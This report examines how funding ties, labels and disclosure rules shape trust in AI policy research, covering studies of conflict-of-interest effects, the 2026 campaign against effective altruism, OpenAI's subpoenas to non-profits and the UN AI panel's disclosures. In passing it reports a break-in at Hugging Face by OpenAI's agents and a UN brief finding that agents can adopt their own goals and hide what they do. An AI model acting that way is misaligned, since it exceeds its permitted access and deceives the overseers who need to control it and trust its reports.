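Research on social media offers one way to look for such gaps. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) sorted 295 papers from leading journals into five subjects. About half the papers had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, such as a grant or joint research. If those ties were unrelated to subject, each subject should have had roughly the same share. Three did, but ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare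 in research on how platforms work.

The pattern fits the suspicion that company money draws attention to users' mistakes and away from product design, but doesn't prove it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who already distrusted the companies might have studied platforms and refused their money. A tenth of the authors also received 79 per cent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, so a few researchers' interests could have a large effect on the pattern.

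A similar study of AI governance could begin with a list of important questions, written by people with different funders and concerns. The list might include how to test for dangerous capabilities, how to compensate victims of a biased system, and whether licences would reduce competition. Readers who did not know who had funded each paper could record which questions it addressed. If researchers with safety grants rarely studied competition, but similar researchers without them often did, Raji's worry would have some support.

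Researchers could test whether the money caused the difference by studying what happened when a funder suddenly disappeared. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund would be useful to study because it had nothing to do with anything the fund's grantees had written. If the grantees kept working on the same questions with other money, the fund had probably chosen people who were already interested in them. If many changed subject when the money stopped, while similar researchers with other funders did not, the grants had probably influenced what they studied. Some might have changed subject only to suit their next funder, but that would also show that funding influenced which questions they asked.

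## What does the label do to how the work is received?

A funding tie can change how readers judge a researcher's conclusions even if it doesn't affect the conclusions themselves. Researchers in medicine, economics and public health have studied this by showing people the same findings with different funders, partners or authors named. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI policy research, even from 2025 or 2026, so the effect there is inferred from other fields.

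### The same findings with a different funder

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in quality, and each summary listed a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. But when quality was equal, they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were only about half as willing to prescribe the drug as when NIH had paid.

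The doctors knew the study was about funding, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. Two similar experiments found little or no effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large impact on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented antipsychotic about the same whether or not the summary disclosed company funding. Psychiatrists who took money from drug companies, or met with their sales representatives, found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

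Members of the public seem to react more strongly to a company's name. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), Besley, McCright and colleagues asked American adults, recruited online, to rate the fairness of a proposed research project on a seven-point scale. Each of the 15 versions named one or more of four partners: Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a campaigning non-profit). The first experiment, with 526 people, concerned trans fats in food, and the second, with 627, genetically modified grain. Including Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second, while including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Neither Purdue nor the agency made a statistically significant difference.

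Adding other partners only partly offset the effect of Kellogg's involvement. Research on trans fats by Kellogg's alone scored 3.64, research by all four partners scored 4.56, and research by Purdue alone scored 5.17, although the gap between the last two could be chance. In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in their own words, and 77 per cent wrote something negative when Kellogg's was a partner, compared with 28 per cent when it was not. If AI research works the same way, naming a hiring tool's maker as a partner in an audit of the tool would reduce public trust in the audit, and adding a university would not restore much of it.

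### Reviewers who had the whole paper

The largest experiment with real papers, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), found that revealing these conflicts had no effect on reviewers' assessments. It ran for nearly four years at an emergency medicine journal that hides authors' names from reviewers, and 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers were randomly assigned to see or not see the authors' declarations of interests, and most manuscripts had at least one reviewer who saw the declaration and one who didn't.

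Among papers whose authors had declared an interest, reviewers who knew about it gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.85. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so the declarations are very unlikely to have lowered scores by more than a trivial amount. The journal's editors had said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper. Most reviewers remembered seeing the declaration and firmly believed that they could correct for an interest once they knew of it, but they didn't do so in their scores.

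John and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found larger effects because a doctor who reads several summaries in a row, each with a different funder, will notice the funder and know that distrusting companies is the respectable response. A reviewer, by contrast, gets one manuscript and no advice on what to do about the declaration. The reviewers also had the full paper, which most readers of AI policy work don't. A congressional aide with ten minutes to read a two-page summary is in a position closer to that of Kesselheim's doctors.

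### Which ties cost the most trust

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, compared many kinds of tie in an autumn 2023 survey of academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read about nine findings, rated how far they believed each one, then learned something about the author or the data and reported how this changed their trust. Trust fell by 28 per cent on average.

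| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The author wanted a seat on a company's board | −42% |
| The author had received a consulting fee from an interested company | −40% |
| The author had received a research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| A Republican donor had reached a conclusion that suits Republicans | −32% |
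| A Democratic donor had reached a conclusion that suits Democrats | −19% |
| The author had already written a book supporting the conclusion | −12% |
| The company that supplied the data had given up its right to review the paper | +12% |

The percentages are approximate because respondents chose phrases such as "somewhat" or "seriously", which Barrios and colleagues converted to 20 and 50 per cent. The rows also concern different papers, so part of the difference between them may come from the subject. Still, control over publication seems to matter more than money. A consulting fee of $1 million reduced readers' trust in an author by 44 per cent, while one of $10,000 reduced it by 37 per cent. This suggests that an AI policy institute may gain more trust by publishing a promise that donors can't review its reports than by taking a smaller grant. But the grants in the survey came from a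 company, so the figures don't apply directly to Ford or Coefficient Giving.

Suspicion also harms researchers who have no conflict of interest. Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39 per cent of the papers in a leading economics journal. Suppose readers expect that rate, and value a paper at 100 if they know it has no conflict and at *v* if they know it has one. If they don't know, they will value it at 0.39*v* + 61. Learning of a conflict cuts this value by 28 per cent, so *v* = 0.72 × (0.39*v* + 61), or about 61. A conflicted paper is therefore worth 39 per cent less than a clean one, but a clean paper is also worth only about 85 to readers who can't tell that it is clean. An AI policy researcher with no ties to either camp could lose trust in the same way if readers assume that someone is paying for the conclusions.

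Conflicts of interest also reduced economists' trust more when they arose outside the economists' own field. For a paper on a trading strategy whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15 per cent among financial economists and 36 per cent among economists who study industries and competition. For a paper on a supermarket merger whose author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company, trust fell by 39 per cent among financial economists and 23 per cent among the other group. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety may likewise be more suspicious of a grant when it went to the other field.

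### Labels for institutions and ideas

A label can change how people judge a text even when it gives no information about funding. UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016) describes an experiment by the political scientist Carey Doberstein, who gave Canadian officials policy reports and changed the supposed author. Officials found a report by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, much more credible when they thought an academic had written it. They found a university economist's study much less credible when they thought it came from the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to AI governance because the officials were judging policy research from think tanks.

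Experts also judge claims partly by their source. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by prominent economists. The participants agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream source or to nobody. Yet 82 per cent of them said that people should judge a statement by its content alone.

Supporters of effective altruism have tested their own labels. Open Philanthropy recommended $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different names for the movement and its ideas (*Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*). According to a summary of Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, people liked specific causes such as AI safety better than broad concepts such as effective altruism, and "longtermism" was consistently less popular than the other terms.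 The label "effective altruist" may therefore lose a researcher more public goodwill than "AI safety researcher". But the participants were judging names, so the results don't show whether attaching one of those names to a paper would make them trust it less.

### When it is reasonable to discount a source

Doctors and journal editors disagreed about whether the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment were wrong to trust company-funded trials less. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, the experimenters were concerned that company funding reduced trust even in large, well-designed trials. They thought a trial's rigour, rather than its funder, should be a primary reason to believe it.

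NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors. It argues that the people who run a trial make many decisions that neither a summary nor a full article can describe, and some of these can favour the company's drug. The published trial still looks rigorous, so a reader who knows that companies have done this has good reason to trust it less. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts this reasoning but points out that examples of bad behaviour by companies don't show how much to discount their work, and that readers may wrongly assume other funders bring no bias.

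The same reasoning applies to AI policy. Suppose an institute reports that 30 unnamed officials support a licensing scheme. Readers can't check whom it interviewed or left out, so they have to rely on its honesty and judgement, and they have reason to be cautious if its funder wants licensing. They could reasonably be cautious about a company's safety tests too, if it doesn't publish the prompts or the failures.

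But suppose the institute makes Raji's argument that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Anyone can check the premises and see whether the conclusion follows. Rejecting the argument because of the institute's donor is a fallacy called circumstantial ad hominem. The donor may be the reason someone made the argument, but that doesn't affect whether it is correct. Readers short of time can still use the donor to decide which reports to check first.

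Many policy papers make arguments that readers can inspect, but those arguments rest on a choice of examples, experts or forecasts that readers can't easily reconstruct. Checking every paper also wouldn't reveal bias in which research gets funded. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link is real, so a reader who checked a sound study of it would have found nothing wrong.

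### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, after several prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration responded partly by attacking a movement. Scribner reports that President Trump called the fears a hoax and compared them to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". The Department of War posted the slogan about Americanism and put forward Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini quotes Pete Hegseth, the department's head, accusing effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to force the military into submission.

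The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers, who did not work for the White House, circulated there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser blamed effective altruism for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, and also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried. Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

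The people named were mostly company leaders, but David Sacks applied his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to organisations linked to effective altruism, which could include almost any institute with a Coefficient Giving grant. A scholar who had used such a grant to study accident reporting could be grouped with a convicted fraudster even if no one in government had read her work. Effective altruism is also a convenient political target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left.

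Critics on the left as well as the right attacked effective altruism. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doom-mongering Trump complained of. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) presented the movement as a justification for the wealth of Silicon Valley's elite. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. A researcher labelled an effective altruist can therefore lose credibility with people on both the left and the right.

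### Researchers' standing and public opinion

The campaign could have damaged researchers' standing, changed what the public thinks about AI, or both. The polls measure only public opinion. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and observes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent held that view.

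So the campaign had not convinced most Americans that the danger was a hoax. But two polls with different questions can't show whether it changed anybody's mind. Worry might have grown faster without it, or some people might have started worrying because of it. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after the campaign, and compare people who had heard the attacks with people who hadn't.

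Those answers also don't show how much people trust AI researchers, since someone can fear AI and still think that the experts who warn about it are cranks. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports that American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that views of AI scientists were less divided by politics. A campaign that ties AI safety to one side of the culture war could deepen that divide, and repeating the survey would show whether it has.

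A few officials' opinions may matter more to a policy researcher than the whole public's. The reported removal of Collin Burns five months earlier suggests that the administration was willing to act on an association with Anthropic. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei because Amodei was "a little too weird". Think tanks had already faced similar treatment in July 2025, when the Defense Department announced that it would stop taking part in events with think tanks that put "America last", citing "the evil of globalism", according to The Signal's *A 'known unknown'* (2025). An institute shut out of such events can still publish, but its staff lose chances to explain their work to the people who might use it.

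### "Woke" as a label for fairness research

"Woke" began as Black American slang for being alert to racism. Critics now use it for left-wing views about race and gender that they consider dogmatic, and some apply it to research on bias in AI. Trump's July 2025 order on the AI models the government buys was titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The administration's AI Action Plan, published within a day of the order, recommended that the standards agency NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

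Fairness researchers depend more on government funding than safety researchers with philanthropic grants do, so the label can hurt them more directly. An official who dislikes "woke" science can cancel a National Science Foundation grant, but one who dislikes effective altruism can't cancel a grant from Coefficient Giving. Agencies have admitted cutting grants for their presumed viewpoints, which is better evidence of harm than anything yet known about the September campaign. However, those grants covered many sciences, and nobody has published a count of the ones that concerned AI fairness.

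Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, worked with Google to develop a ten-shade skin-tone scale that helps engineers check whether image software works on darker skin. In 2025 he said he was not worried about products that already used the scale, since companies want their cameras to work for customers worldwide. But he thought funding for new projects of this kind could fall as the political mood changed. The scale serves an ordinary commercial purpose, but critics who don't look closely might call it woke because it deals with skin colour.

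Job losses are harder to trace to the label. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google, but the disputes concerned a paper and the company's conduct rules. Opponents may have seen both women as activists, but that would not show that Google dismissed them for it.

The word "activist" may also hurt a researcher with some audiences and help with others. In a study by Besley and colleagues, the public saw partnerships as fairer when they were told that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, was involved. Canadian officials in UBC Okanagan's research found a study less credible when it carried the name of a left-leaning think tank. By the same pattern, a civil rights group's report on biased hiring software could persuade newspaper readers but not the ministry that has to write the rules.

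### How researchers adapt

In 2021 Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI at Western University in Canada, refused $60,000 from Google in protest at its treatment of Gebru and Mitchell. AI Now has a standing policy of refusing corporate donations. Both acted on principle, but refusing the money also removes a funding tie that critics could use to label them. Well-funded researchers can refuse money more easily than a doctoral student whose only offer comes from a company or a controversial foundation.

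Changing words is a relatively easy way to try to avoid a label. Scientists with NIH grants could keep some projects by removing the language of diversity, and advocates of AI safety can avoid the name of effective altruism. Anthropic has worked to distance itself from the movement, according to Curi and Caputo. One of its early employees, the philosopher Amanda Askell, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Such statements may be sincere. But as a label becomes more damaging, people who do belong have more reason to deny it, so a denial becomes weaker evidence and people who never belonged have a harder time convincing anyone.

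Researchers may also avoid co-authors whose names would place them in a camp, or drop a subject altogether. These decisions are nearly impossible to count, because unwritten papers leave no record and few researchers would want to admit their reasons. Barrios and colleagues noticed signs that economists' fear of publishing controversial results may influence research, but left the matter for later work. Think tanks can censor themselves to please funders as well as to avoid critics. Responsible Statecraft cites Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas's study of nuclear weapons research, which found that the most generous funders had a significant influence on the field. Responsible Statecraft also gives fear of political retribution as one reason American think tanks may keep their donors private.

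### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, seeking information about their funding. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had asked the court to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company, and it wanted to know whether he was behind the groups. They included Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had campaigned against the restructuring. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them.

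Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public that October. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home, and that OpenAI was asking for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been supporting a state law that would require leading AI companies to publish their safety plans. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked him for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others his group had talked to about the restructuring.

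Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding its critics. If Musk had secretly funded them, a court would have wanted to know, since he owned a rival AI company. But OpenAI didn't need a critic's messages about a separate state law to find out who that critic's donors were. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the company's conduct did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

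A group that answers such a demand has to pay lawyers and may expose people who spoke to it in confidence, even if it has nothing to hide. Johnston said the dispute had also made insurers unwilling to cover the Midas Project against claims over what it published.

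## Can disclosure of interests replace guesswork about loyalties?

Under formal disclosure, experts list their own jobs, grants and investments, so nobody has to piece them together from donor lists and career profiles. The United Nations relies on this for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the technology for governments. Critics have still questioned whether the panel favours one camp's concerns and whether it is too close to people who fund AI companies.

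### What the UN panel discloses

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after their appointment. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity and without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Unpaid experts have to earn a living elsewhere, so a panel like this can't avoid outside interests altogether.

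The main jobs of the UN AI panel's members are public. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

Even a published job title helps readers check an accusation. When the Assembly voted on the appointments, Ukraine's representative warned of a potential conflict of interest because Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank, according to a United Nations summary of the debate. The membership list describes the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, which means he works for the bank but does not run it.

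The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026 and named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel did not publish how much each donor gave, how much of this was in kind, or what conditions the donors set. It also published no declarations of interest from individual members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these gaps were not evidence of capture.

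The members had made declarations. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed safeguards where necessary, including that a member would stand aside from some work. Outsiders still have to trust that officials asked the right questions.

### Judgement or membership?

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's priorities. They thought it had emphasized the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and had covered the harm and inequality caused by existing systems in much less depth. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt these members' integrity. But the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected a considered judgement or just who was on the panel.

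The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows this emphasis less obviously than the criticism suggests. Its summary covers sexual abuse images, deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, and the erosion of public trust before it turns to loss of control. Two chapters on human rights, democracy, culture and child safety take up about five pages, while the chapter on security, which also covers the environment, has about three. Page counts are a crude measure, since the panel could discuss catastrophic risk in any chapter, but the report clearly gives present harms serious attention.

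The panel's next publication fits the criticism better. On 21 September it released its first single-theme brief, on loss of control. It was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer, which any panel on AI might have wanted to examine. If the panel had published a ranked list of topics beforehand, readers could have seen whether the incident changed its priorities or confirmed them.

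Of the 40 short biographies in the panel's membership list, six mention ethics or "responsible AI", one mentions AI safety and another mentions alignment. Someone sorting the panel by these keywords would probably put it in the ethics camp. But Tucker and colleagues were writing about its most prominent members, and a co-chair can influence a report more than several ordinary members.

The donors, like the keywords, would suggest an ethics panel, since the Omidyar Network has funded AI Now and Data & Society and belongs to Humanity AI. But Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, still associated the panel with the safety side, linking its definition of AI to an orientation towards existential risk that he attributed to Yoshua Bengio, one of its two co-chairs. He objected that the definition left out the people who develop and train the systems.

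Omidyar money has supported both the panel and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Salvaggio and by Tucker's group. Tech Policy Press disclosed its grant below the article by Tucker and colleagues, who disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel and that their laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Dignum's old role could have made her protective of the panel or disappointed in it, and the disclosure does not help readers decide which. They can still check her main complaint by looking for the missing amounts.

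Panel members broadly agreed with the findings, but the UN did not expect anyone to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel also set out its disagreements, with the reasons for each position. This would reveal more about members' beliefs than any list of grants, because readers would know which members thought loss of control likely and would not have to infer it from who employs them.

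### Ties to the funders of AI companies

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, published on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel had published its brief on OpenAI's agents four days earlier.

The General Assembly required members to disclose conflicts of interest because it expected them to have some. If the UN officials who admitted to conflicts meant that members had declared their interests and agreed to stand aside where necessary, the system was working as intended. But readers would have good reason to distrust the brief if the officials meant that someone with an undeclared stake in OpenAI had helped write it. Published declarations would let readers see which was the case.

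Donor ties can also be very indirect. Bengio founded LawZero, an AI safety research non-profit that started in June 2025 with $30 million from backers including the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. A critic could link Anthropic to the panel through Tallinn, LawZero and Bengio, but would still have to explain how that link affected the panel's findings.

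The brief was critical of the industry. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's findings that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Two days later Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). That seems an odd position for someone trying to repay a company's investors, though critics such as Deborah Raji would reply that licences protect the companies already in the lead.

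Three years earlier, Byline Times had also published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by an organisation called The Citizens into a British government taskforce. Its headline included the phrase "Conflicts of Interest and the Spectre of Effective Altruism". A declaration of interests could settle the accusation about conflicts of interest, but it would not settle the one about effective altruism unless the form asked members what they believed, and few people would want a government to ask that.

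### Rules at other scientific bodies

The UN's AI panel has to write most of its own rules. Oweke notes that governments set the conflict-of-interest policy for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the resolution that created the AI panel left such procedures open. Tucker and colleagues compare how three older bodies handle declarations of interests. They prefer the most public system, used by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. The bodies also differ in what experts must declare and when they must stand aside.

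| Body | What experts declare | Who sees it | Who must stand aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Jobs, consulting, shares, patents and research funding linked to drug companies | Anyone, through a searchable database | Current company employees and shareholders can't normally join its committees; weaker ties bring narrower limits |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents and relevant public positions | WHO staff see the form; relevant interests are open to the meeting and to readers of its report | Staff can admit an expert, exclude them from part of the work or exclude them completely |
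| IPCC | Significant current interests, financial or professional, that bear on the role | A standing committee, in confidence | Someone who can't resolve a conflict can't normally take the role |

The EMA's approach would have barred the four employees of American technology companies from the UN panel, along with members who run their own AI businesses. Under the WHO's approach, most of them could stay on the panel but might have to leave the room when it discussed their employer. The IPCC's approach would leave the public about as well informed as it is now. A strict ban is easier in medicine, which has many qualified academics without company ties, than in AI, where a few companies have much of the direct experience.

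The IPCC also separates conflict of interest from bias, by which it means a strongly held point of view. Under its policy, someone who sincerely believes something and gains nothing from it has no conflict. The IPCC handles bias by choosing teams of authors with different perspectives. This distinction closely resembles the one between capture and belonging to a camp, which suggests that declarations can deal only with capture.

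Organisers can also limit ties without publishing them. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that each of the panel's working groups should have no more than three experts with ties to industry. Organisers can apply a cap like this without judging any expert's honesty. But to cap the ethics and safety camps, they would first have to decide who belonged to each, which would turn the labels into official categories.

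Any of these systems can miss conflicts that arise from a combination of roles. Kahl's example is Bengio's work for Britain. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute he founded. It chose Mila without competition, partly because he chaired the International AI Safety Report. That July he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund, which later awarded LawZero up to £697,756.

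The government told the House of Lords that the board had no part in choosing grants. It did not say what interests the board's members had declared, and it did not publish its assessment of conflicts in the Mila contract. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. Each decision may have been proper, but separate assessments don't show that anyone considered the roles together. A public register listing all of an expert's current roles and grants would let outsiders do that.

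### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure can change the advice itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The researchers told some estimators that their adviser earned more for a high estimate.

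Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the conflict stayed secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were higher than those of people who received conflicted advice without a warning.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. A policy researcher could react in the same way and argue more strongly for licensing because a note on the first page discloses the funder.

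Conditions in the experiment were very different from those at a think tank, though. The advisers were strangers who gave a single number and earned money directly from a high answer. A governance scholar has a reputation to protect and makes arguments that rivals can examine, and few grants pay more for one conclusion than another. The result is more worrying in the case of a paid consultant who advises a minister in private.

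Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and found that advisers were more likely to refuse one they would have to disclose. For an AI panel, disclosure may therefore work better on some ties than on others. A candidate can sell shares in an AI company before filling in the form, but can't easily give up a salary to join an unpaid panel.

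### What think tanks publish about donors

Most AI policy researchers never serve on a UN panel, so readers depend on what the researchers' institutes choose to publish about their funding. US law does not require think tanks to name their donors publicly. Charities report large donors to the tax authority, which keeps most of the names confidential. But private foundations must list the grants they make, so readers can often find a grant in the foundation's records even if the recipient never mentions it.

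Think tanks vary widely in how much they disclose about their funding. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, rated the transparency of 50 leading American think tanks. They judged nine fully transparent and 23 partly transparent, while 18 revealed nothing about their donors. Most institutes that study AI fall between full disclosure and none. CSET and CNAS group their donors by size of gift, and AI Now displays its funders' logos.

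An institute's donor list does not show who paid for a particular report. Readers of a paper on AI licensing would learn more from a short note in the paper stating which donor paid for it, how much, for what purpose, and whether the donor could see or change a draft. The donor's access to drafts matters most for trust, if readers of AI policy resemble the economists and members of the public whose trust in a paper fell more over a company's right to review it than over the company's funding. Such a note would also spare colleagues who worked on other projects with other funds from suspicion over that donor's money.

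Disclosing more also gives critics more to cite. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, partly because it collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The article placed METR in an emerging "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". RAND itself publishes the federal share of its revenue. That share is poor evidence of partisanship, because RAND has taken federal money under presidents of both parties.

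When disclosure is voluntary, think tanks that name their donors can be labelled as ethics or safety partisans because of their funding, while those that hide their donors can more easily avoid such labels. This gives every think tank a reason to reveal less. Journals, parliamentary committees and conference organisers could reduce the disadvantage of being open by requiring the same funding statement from everyone who submits work or gives evidence, whether others see them as ethics or safety researchers.
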